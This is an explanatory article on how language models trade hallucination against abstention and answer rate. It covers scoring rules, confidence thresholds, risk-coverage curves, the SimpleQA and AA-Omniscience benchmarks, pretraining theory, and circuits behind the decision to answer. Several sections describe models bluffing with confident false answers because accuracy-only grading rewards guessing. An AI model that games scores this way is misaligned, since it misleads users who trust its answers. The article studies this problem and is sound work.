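# Tradeoffs between hallucination, abstention and answer rate in language models

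## What are hallucination, abstention and answer rate, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to a prompt. When asked a factual question, it can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or decline because it lacks the knowledge. Most wrong answers are *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements that the model presents as fact. A response such as "I don't know" is an *abstention*. (Refusing a harmful request is different, because no knowledge is missing.) The *answer rate*, called *coverage* in the older literature, is the share of all questions that the model attempts. The tradeoff is that a model that attempts more questions will usually give more correct answers but also more false ones.

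In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn. Abstaining would have been better each time.

Researchers define hallucination in slightly different ways. Some call a statement a hallucination only if it has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Others separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt (such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK"), from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The tests below use short questions with a single right answer, so nearly all the hallucinations they count are extrinsic.

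Developers build these models in two stages. In *pretraining*, they fit the model to a very large body of text, typically by having it predict each word from the words before it. The resulting base model assigns probabilities to continuations, and it can continue a sentence plausibly whether or not the continuation is true. In *post-training*, they use further examples and feedback to turn the base model into a usable assistant, often partly to reduce hallucinations.

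*Reinforcement learning* is a common post-training method. The model produces a response, a grader (a person, a program or another model) assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward for "I don't know" can therefore affect how often the model guesses. Reinforcement learning also produces *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI (2025) describes this kind of training for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in their system card, a safety report that accompanies a release.

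### Four measures from three counts

Suppose a tester puts N questions to a model and counts c correct answers, w wrong answers and a abstentions, so that N = c + w + a. Four measures follow:

- accuracy = c / N
- error rate = w / N
- answer rate = (c + w) / N
- risk = w / (c + w)

Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. Error rate and risk both count wrong answers, but the error rate divides them by all questions and risk divides them by attempted questions only. The error rate therefore equals the answer rate times the risk, and accuracy equals the answer rate times one minus the risk. A developer can lower the error rate by making the model answer fewer questions or by making a larger share of its answers correct, and readers can't tell from the error rate alone which happened.

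Take two invented models and 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | 30% | 10% |
| Answer rate | 90% | 60% |
| Risk | 33.3% | 16.7% |

A has the highest accuracy, by ten points, but B has the lowest error rate and risk, with a third of A's errors and half its risk. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably want A, while someone who acts on the answers unchecked probably wants B.

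The rankings disagree because each measure puts a different value on an abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the error rate counts it the same as a correct one. Accuracy minus error rate puts it halfway between. Risk excludes abstentions, which is a problem because a model that answers only one question in a hundred has a risk of zero if that answer is correct.

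Some of the 40 questions that B declined may be ones it would have answered correctly. Declining those is called *over-abstention*, and the three counts in the table don't show it. To measure it, a tester has to make the model answer the questions it declined.

### The confidence threshold

A scoring rule can make the value of an abstention explicit. One such rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the *error penalty*. Under this rule, model A scores 60 − 30L and model B scores 50 − 10L. A leads 60 to 50 when L = 0, the two tie at 45 when L = 0.5, and B leads 40 to 30 when L = 1.

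The same rule settles what a model should do with a single question. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is the better choice when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L) = t.

The quantity t is the *confidence threshold*. When L = 0, the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. The threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3, and 90% when L = 9.

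The threshold also explains why A and B tie at L = 0.5. To match A's totals, B would have to make 30 more attempts, getting 10 right and 20 wrong. That success rate of one third equals the threshold, 0.5/1.5, so the extra attempts would earn 10 points and lose 10. A scores higher than B when L is below 0.5, and B scores higher when L is above it.

None of this is new. Chow worked out the rule in 1970 for pattern recognition, where a machine that reads characters, say, can reject an unclear one. In the form that Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give it, the machine should abstain whenever the expected loss from its best prediction exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, relate the threshold to a ratio of costs:

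(cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

A score of 1 is a cost of −1, so with the points above this becomes (0 + 1)/(L + 1), or 1/(1 + L). That is the largest chance of being wrong at which answering scores at least as well as abstaining on average, and subtracting it from 1 gives L/(1 + L) again.

Papers express the threshold in different ways. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, so the classifier must be more than 80% sure to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), on systems that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4 for an error, which also sets the threshold at 80%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prefer to give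 t points for an abstention and none for an error. A test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as one that deducts 3 points for an error.

The formula can't supply L itself. Kalai and colleagues (2026) contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. Even for a single application, the value of L may be hard to justify. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of setting costs for the disengagement of a car's autopilot.

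The rule also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of p. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated model reports 75% confidence on a large set of answers, 75% of them are correct. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, tested the calibration of OpenAI models in two ways. First, they asked the models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. Answers with higher percentages were correct more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. More frequent answers were also correct more often, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal.

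An overconfident model can answer questions it should abstain on, even if its confidence is higher on the questions it is more likely to get right. For example, a model might report 95% confidence on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and 90% on questions it gets right 30% of the time. Under a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, it would answer all of them because both reported figures are above the 80% threshold. It would lose an average of 0.5 points per question in the first group and 2.5 in the second. It should have abstained on both groups, since its actual accuracy on each is below 80%.

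### The risk-coverage curve

Because no single L suits every use, it helps to look at all the thresholds together. A tester has the model answer every question and records a confidence for each answer. The tester then keeps only the answers above some confidence level, calculates their coverage and risk, and repeats this at other levels. Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the tradeoff this name and described its geometry. At one end of the curve, the system answers everything and has its ordinary risk, while at the other it answers only where it can guarantee no errors, which in the general case may mean answering nothing. In between, the problem and the amount of training data limit which combinations of risk and coverage any method can achieve.

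Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks that classify images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one threshold let their network classify 98% of the test images with a risk of 5.7%. A stricter threshold reduced the risk to 0.9%, but the network then classified only 79% of the images. The network itself was unchanged, so these results are two points on the same curve, and moving along it to lower the risk always reduces coverage.

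A second experiment in their paper shows how a better confidence signal improves the curve. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they ranked a network's answers by two signals: the network's highest output value, and how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the first signal left an error of 10% among the classified images, and the second left more than 20%. The network was the same in both cases, but the first signal was better at ranking wrong answers last. The curve also improves when the network gets more answers right.

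Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a model needs to rank its answers well by confidence to have a good curve, but it doesn't need to be calibrated. The overconfident model in the example above could therefore have a good curve and still decide badly whether to answer or abstain when given a stated penalty for wrong answers.

Choosing L in Chow's rule amounts to choosing a point on the curve. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of posing the problem: assign a loss to abstaining, cap the risk and maximise coverage, or require a minimum coverage and minimise risk. They prove that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and abstain on those above a cutoff (with a coin toss for cases exactly at the cutoff, if necessary).

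The table doesn't show whether A and B are on the same curve, because it gives only one point for each model. Suppose a tester makes B answer the 30 declined questions it is most confident about. If 10 of those answers are right, B matches A's result exactly, and the models differed only in how readily they answered. If 20 are right, B has 70 correct and 20 wrong at A's answer rate, a risk of 22% against A's 33%, so B is the better model despite its lower accuracy in the table. If only 3 are right, B's risk is 41%, and A is better at that answer rate.

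Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Measured over all questions, the first has a much lower error rate (0.05% against 8%) but also much lower accuracy (4.95% against 72%). The second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at *matched coverage*, meaning the same answer rate for both. When full curves are available, the area under each curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better.

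The error rate alone can mislead, because a model can lower it by abstaining at random. Suppose model A withholds a random third of its 90 answers. On average, it now has 40 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Its error rate has dropped from 30% to 20%, but its risk is still 33.3% because it has become no better at choosing which questions to answer. At the same answer rate of 60%, model B has a risk of 16.7%, so its abstentions are much better chosen than random ones by A.

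### How SimpleQA, PersonQA and AA-Omniscience count answers

Published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with their own grading rules. The main number reported also varies by benchmark or publisher, and *hallucination rate* has no standard denominator.

**SimpleQA** is a benchmark of 4,326 short questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2024. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Hired trainers wrote the questions so that each has one indisputable answer that does not change over time, and the team kept a question only if a second trainer independently reached the same answer. To make the questions hard, the trainers could keep one only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore far higher than they would be on the questions people ordinarily ask.

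A ChatGPT model with a long instruction grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer, such as the wrong footballer's name, is graded incorrect even if the response expresses uncertainty. A vague response that doesn't contradict the right answer is graded not attempted, for instance "more than 50k" when the answer is 120k. The researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later published *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, citing wrong labels, duplicates and an unbalanced choice of topics in the original.

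SimpleQA reports accuracy and "correct given attempted", which is one minus the risk. It also reports their harmonic mean, the F-score. Wei and colleagues describe a loophole in the F-score, which is that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises it in expectation. Their formula, 2c/(2c + 2w + a), implies an even lower threshold. A guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the F-score the model would have without it. Model B has an F-score of 62.5%, so attempts that succeed one time in three are enough to raise it, and A, which is B plus 30 such attempts, scores slightly higher at 63.2%. For a weak model with an F-score of 10%, even a guess with a one in fifteen chance would raise the expected score. Wei and colleagues suggest avoiding the loophole with an explicit penalty for wrong answers, though someone then has to choose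 the size of the penalty.

**PersonQA** is OpenAI's set of questions about people, built from publicly available facts. The o3 system card reports accuracy and a hallucination rate for both PersonQA and SimpleQA. OpenAI describes the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated, without giving a denominator. The two figures can't both be shares of attempted questions, because they would then always sum to 1, and for the older model o1 on SimpleQA they sum to 0.91. The hallucination rate could still be wrong answers divided by either all questions or attempted questions. These would be 30% and 33% for model A, but 10% and 17% for model B, which abstains more.

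**AA-Omniscience** (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. The models get no search tools, and their prompt includes a note that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. SimpleQA's questions carry no such note, so a model may well abstain more on AA-Omniscience for that reason alone.

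The AA-Omniscience grader, a Google model, has a fourth category for partly correct answers, which are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. It is also more lenient than SimpleQA towards hedged answers. In one of its sample cases, a response says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. AA-Omniscience counts this as not attempted. SimpleQA would very likely count it as an error, because its rules penalise a wrong name even when the response hedges.

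The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of questions and multiplied by 100. This is the penalty rule with L = 1 and a threshold of one half. Model A would score 30 and model B 40. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They mention a penalty of half a point as a possible change, which would make A and B tie.

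The benchmark's hallucination rate needs more care. It is

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained),

so the denominator is every question that the model did *not* get right. The figure measures what a model does when it fails to produce the correct answer, whether it asserts something false or holds back. It does not measure how often the model is wrong. Model A, with 30 wrong answers and 10 abstentions, has a hallucination rate of 75% and an error rate of 30%. A model with 90 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and a single abstention would have a hallucination rate of 90%, though only 9 of its 100 answers are false. One with 10 correct, 20 wrong and 70 abstentions would have a rate of 22% and more than twice as many false answers. Random abstention distorts this number as well: the lottery that left A's risk unchanged would cut its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate from 75% to 33%. The index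 would register the damage, falling from 30 to 20.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* renamed the index the Net Score and also dropped the questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version. The hallucination rate's denominator excludes questions that a model answered correctly. A model that had answered every dropped question correctly would therefore have lower accuracy and a lower Net Score on the new version, but the same hallucination rate.

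## Why do models produce false answers when they could say they do not know?

Guessing starts in pretraining. The training text consists mostly of people stating things they know, and a model that matches this text closely will also state things, including things it had no chance to learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a formal version of this idea. One example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard can sensibly suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if the same model writes whole sentences of this kind unaided, nearly all of them will be false, because most plausible combinations of person, meal, place and day never happened.

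The theorem did not cover prompts or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues added both in their 2026 paper, using an argument based on a simpler task than writing.

### From writing text to judging it

The simpler task is to decide whether a given text is valid. The set of plausible texts consists of valid texts (V) and errors (E). We assume that the training text contains no errors, since real mistakes in it would only make things worse. Half of the texts to classify are drawn from the training text, and the other half are picked at random from the errors.

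Any language model can do this task after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The generative error rate is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training text.

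The 2 comes from the two ways of mislabelling a text:

- An error can sit above the threshold. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much.
- A valid text can sit below the threshold. Say that such texts make up 30% of the training text and therefore 15% of the pile. If δ is zero, the model also spends 30% of its output on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that, at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of the 30% is errors.

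Birthdays provide a simple check of the bound. Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. It therefore classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid texts incorrectly, for a misclassification rate of 50%. The bound is then 100% minus 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

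A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, this model has a δ of 1, so the bound no longer requires any errors. The theorem therefore implies that, on facts it can't learn, a model must either produce falsehoods or depart from the text it was fitted to.

Pretraining discourages a large δ. If a model gives too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its fit. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss under this kind of scaling, so δ should be close to zero once training has settled, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration, which is different from the calibration of a model's confidence in its answers. A model that answers "I don't know"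 when asked for any birthday it hasn't seen may have excellent confidence estimates and a large δ.

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can reduce hallucination while making a model less calibrated. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, though they note that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration.

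### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to judge spelling and grammar well from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays don't. In the *arbitrary facts* setting of Kalai and colleagues, each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so knowing everyone else's birthday doesn't help a model predict the next one.

An estimator due to Alan Turing can predict how often a model will encounter a birthday that wasn't in its training text. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are of people whose birthday comes up only once, perhaps in an obituary. The other 800 repeat birthdays such as Einstein's. Then about 20% of further mentions from the same source will concern someone who isn't in the training text. The model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones for those people, so its labels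 are no better than chance. This produces a misclassification rate of about 10% across all mentions, and doubling that rate gives 20%.

This is the *singleton bound*: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a calibrated pretrained model gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people.) The precise version, for a share s of singletons among N training examples, holds with 99% probability:

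error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and a δ of zero, the two middle terms take off about half a point each and leave 19%. With a million examples, the third term alone takes off almost 12 points and the guarantee falls below 8%. The round figure of 20% therefore assumes a very large training set.

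Putting plenty of "I don't know" responses into the training text isn't enough to prevent false answers, as a proof by Kalai and colleagues shows. They construct a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton share. The model outputs the birthdays it has seen in training. For other people, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. If 30% of the training responses about an obscure person's birthday are "I don't know", the model abstains 30% of the time and guesses the other 70%.

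Abstentions in training text depend on what the writer knew. An obituary writer knows the person's birthday and states it, so a model trained on obituaries learns to state birthdays. More abstentions in the text reduce errors proportionally, but they don't teach the model to abstain on the questions it can't answer.

The bound doesn't apply to facts that appear many times. This is consistent with models rarely getting country capitals wrong, but it doesn't explain why they have often invented references to books and articles, which usually appear in several places, such as the author's own web page. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from a poor model, in the sense that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their clearest example of a poor model is the old trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It can't distinguish "She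 lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is probably a similar failure. Models receive text in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not letter by letter. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts correctly by first spelling out the word. A better method fixes this error without the new facts that a model would need to give a birthday it had never seen.

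All of this concerns pretrained models. Models still guess often after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

### Testing the singleton bound

Nobody outside a developer can easily count how often each fact appears in a commercial model's training text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which PNAS published in February 2026, therefore built small models on data they controlled. ("Monofacts" are facts that appear once.)

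The first models in the study were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily produce a false record, for instance by naming an actor's real co-star and then a film the co-star made without that actor. As the share of training records that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate (false records divided by all records generated) rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

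That supports the direction of the theory, but it is a weak test of the bound. If the singleton share alone set the minimum, the rate should have reached 100%. It could stay lower because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns say that the exact coefficients varied too much between models to determine, and that they tested only the qualitative relationship. The journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by researchers not connected to the theory would be useful.

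Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small, older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Late in training, they deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating 5% of the examples ten times. On a training set where about 28% of the facts appeared once, this reduced the smaller T5's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. When prompted for specific facts, the model was about as accurate as before the repetition, but its accuracy would have kept improving slowly without it.

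The effect also depended heavily on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%. Today's chat models mostly share GPT-2's basic design, so the 40% figure is probably weak evidence about them.

Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating the model's probability on facts it has learned well, which leaves less for the uncertain ones. They warn that such a model may keep producing the repeated facts. It may therefore make fewer false statements partly because it makes a narrower range of statements.

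### Avoiding false output and covering everything true

A separate branch of theory studies what a system must give up to avoid false output. A system that only outputs "I am a language model" never says anything false, but it isn't much use. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) ask whether a system can avoid all false output and still have what they call *breadth*, the ability to produce everything valid.

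In this setup, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings, and any string outside it counts as a hallucination. The learner is given a list of candidate languages but is not told which is the true one. It receives more and more valid examples and has to produce valid strings that are not among them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown earlier in 2024 that some algorithm can always do this without errors from some point on, for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their algorithm avoided errors by narrowing its output, and they left open whether that narrowing was necessary.

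To see the difficulty, suppose the valid strings are either all the integers or all the integers from some unknown minimum upwards. The learner has seen many examples, the lowest of which is −12. It can keep outputting numbers larger than those it has seen and never be wrong. But a learner with breadth must eventually produce −13, −14 and so on if there is no minimum, and all of those are invalid if the minimum is −12. No finite set of valid examples can show whether there is a minimum.

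Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a learner can't identify the true language from valid examples alone, then no system of a very broad type can achieve both error-free output and breadth. The type includes any system that writes one token at a time, as language models do. The proof is by contradiction. For any system of this type, one can check whether it could ever output a given string. If its possible outputs matched the true language exactly, these checks would be enough to identify the language, which is impossible by assumption. Older results by Gold and Angluin show that for most interesting lists of candidate languages, the true one can't be identified from valid examples alone.

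The impossibility disappears when the learner also sees examples labelled *invalid*. For instance, being told that −13 is false resolves the question immediately. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training may provide this kind of information, which would help to explain why it can reduce hallucination without making a model repeat itself.

The other is that breadth in this sense is very demanding. Allowing the system to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help, at least for systems whose output eventually settles, but allowing it to miss half of them does. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually stops making errors and still covers half of the true language, for any list of candidates that can be numbered. Half is also the most that any algorithm can guarantee,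 because it may not repeat the examples, and these can make up the other half. Panigrahi and colleagues also study collections of candidates too large to be numbered. For any error rate above zero, they find such a collection that a system can handle only by making errors at that rate forever.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that error-free output is also impossible when the system must produce the preferred strings promptly, but that allowing occasional errors restores breadth.

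These results are about producing text without end, so they apply only loosely to a chatbot asked for one birthday. The chatbot doesn't need to be able to state every birthday, and it can abstain, which the learner in these models cannot do. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies how large a set of questions a system can be guaranteed to cover without giving a false answer when it may answer yes, answer no or decline.

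### What happens inside a trained model

None of these theorems describes how a trained model comes to answer or abstain. In 2025, Anthropic reported finding a default "can't answer" circuit in its model Claude, which is suppressed when the model recognizes a familiar name. On this account, the model can give a false answer when a name is familiar enough to switch the circuit off but the model lacks the fact in question.

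In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind the decision to answer or abstain in ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which was missing.

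Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time. If you picked one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average. So the models carried information about which questions they couldn't answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

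To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component in these models. They tuned the gates to widen the difference in margin between answerable and unanswerable questions, while applying pressure to open all the gates in one run and to close them all in another. The components whose gates resisted the pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering tended to sit in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. A model seems to develop a tendency to answer first and then correct it, often by too little.

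This is close to the reverse of Anthropic's account, in which the model declines by default and answers only when something else switches that default off. The two accounts may be compatible, since Anthropic's concerns familiar and unfamiliar names, while the other concerns questions that nobody could answer from the material given. But it is too early to assume that abstention has a single mechanism.

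Nguyen and colleagues then intervened, by multiplying the output of one group of components by up to three. False commitments are answers to unanswerable questions, and false abstentions are abstentions on answerable ones. (The second is broader than over-abstention, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong anyway.)

| | False commitment | False abstention | Average of the two |
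|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Abstaining components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| Answering components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% |

The last column shows the share of wrong decisions on an even mix of the two kinds of question, which barely changes. Turning up the abstaining components removed a third of the false commitments but added almost exactly as many abstentions on answerable questions. The intervention changes how readily the models answer but doesn't make them better at telling which questions to answer.

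Intervening on these components shows that they influence the decision, which a correlation alone couldn't show. It is weaker evidence that each component simply favours answering or abstaining. When the researchers removed the components labelled as favouring answering, the models answered more often, not less. They switched from abstaining to answering in 31.7% of cases and the other way in only 3.4%. They also became much worse at separating questions they should answer from those they shouldn't, so these components do more than push towards an answer. Amplifying the answering components by factors of 10 to 1,000 almost eliminated false abstentions, while amplifying the abstaining ones as much never eliminated false commitments. The researchers take this as a sign that the abstaining signal is inherently weaker. However, amplification this extreme overwhelms nearly everything else in the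 model, so it is unclear how much the result reveals about normal operation.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results from reading the circuit's activity than from amplifying it. They trained a small classifier on the activity of the circuit's components and used it to decide when the models should abstain. The classifier made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margin, and false abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. On an even mix of questions, those figures imply that false commitments also fell, to about 25%. A classifier of the same size trained on random components outside the circuit did no better than the models' own margin. The circuit therefore contains some of the information needed for a better decision, but the models fail to use it.

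It is unclear whether the same holds for a forgotten birthday. Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that have no answer or that lack the necessary material. They say explicitly that they don't address wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the errors that SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience count. A model may well detect that a passage is missing a sentence and still have no signal that the date it is about to give is wrong.

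## Does grading on accuracy alone reward guessing?

Most benchmarks give a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer being correct.

When grading counts only accuracy, at least one guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Any question has a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. The model doesn't know which responses the grader will accept, but it can estimate each one's probability of being accepted. The grader always accepts at least one response that isn't an abstention, so the probabilities for the non-abstentions sum to at least 1, and at least one of them must be above zero. That response has a positive expected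 score, while every abstention scores zero.

How much guessing raises a score depends on the chance that a random guess is right. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers. On a test with four options per question, guessing randomly on the other 40 raises its expected score from 60 to 70. If the questions ask for birthdays, the same guessing adds only about 0.1 points.

Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimize for benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A model trained to abstain when it is unsure will usually make fewer lucky guesses, which lowers its accuracy. The training method then looks worse, and developers are less likely to adopt it. On this account, guessing survives post-training even though developers know of ways to reduce it. The arithmetic is certain, but the paper has no direct data on whether developers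 behave this way.

### What popular benchmarks give for "I don't know"

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two rank models on SWE-bench and on Humanity's Last Exam. The four leaderboards cover ten benchmarks in total.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for abstaining |
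|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Multiple-choice exams | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | Mathematics problems | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | None |
| IFEval | Following formatting instructions | None in practice |
| SWE-bench | Fixing real software problems | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | None |
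| WildBench | Real user chats | A little |

Even WildBench probably favours guessing. A language model grades each response from 1 to 10. It is told to give 3 or 4 to responses that don't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to "fair" responses that contain factual errors or hallucinations. A response of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Using a language model as the grader can further reward bluffing, because a wrong answer may also earn a point. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model graders sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions as correct, even in mathematics.

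Ten benchmarks from four leaderboards is a small sample, and the researchers chose it themselves. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which credit abstention. In one of these, a test of social bias, the model reads that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing and has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the leaderboards that get the most attention leave out most such tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining.

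### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small OpenAI models, which they ran on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins by 4.6 points. It also gives nearly four times as many false answers. With an error penalty of L, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8L and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8L, and the two are equal when

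L = (20.6 − 16.0) / (76.8 − 20.8) = 4.6/56.0 ≈ 0.08.

Any larger penalty puts GPT-5-mini ahead, so someone who thinks a false answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good should prefer it. At L = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and the other model scores −56.2, but a model that declined every question would beat both.

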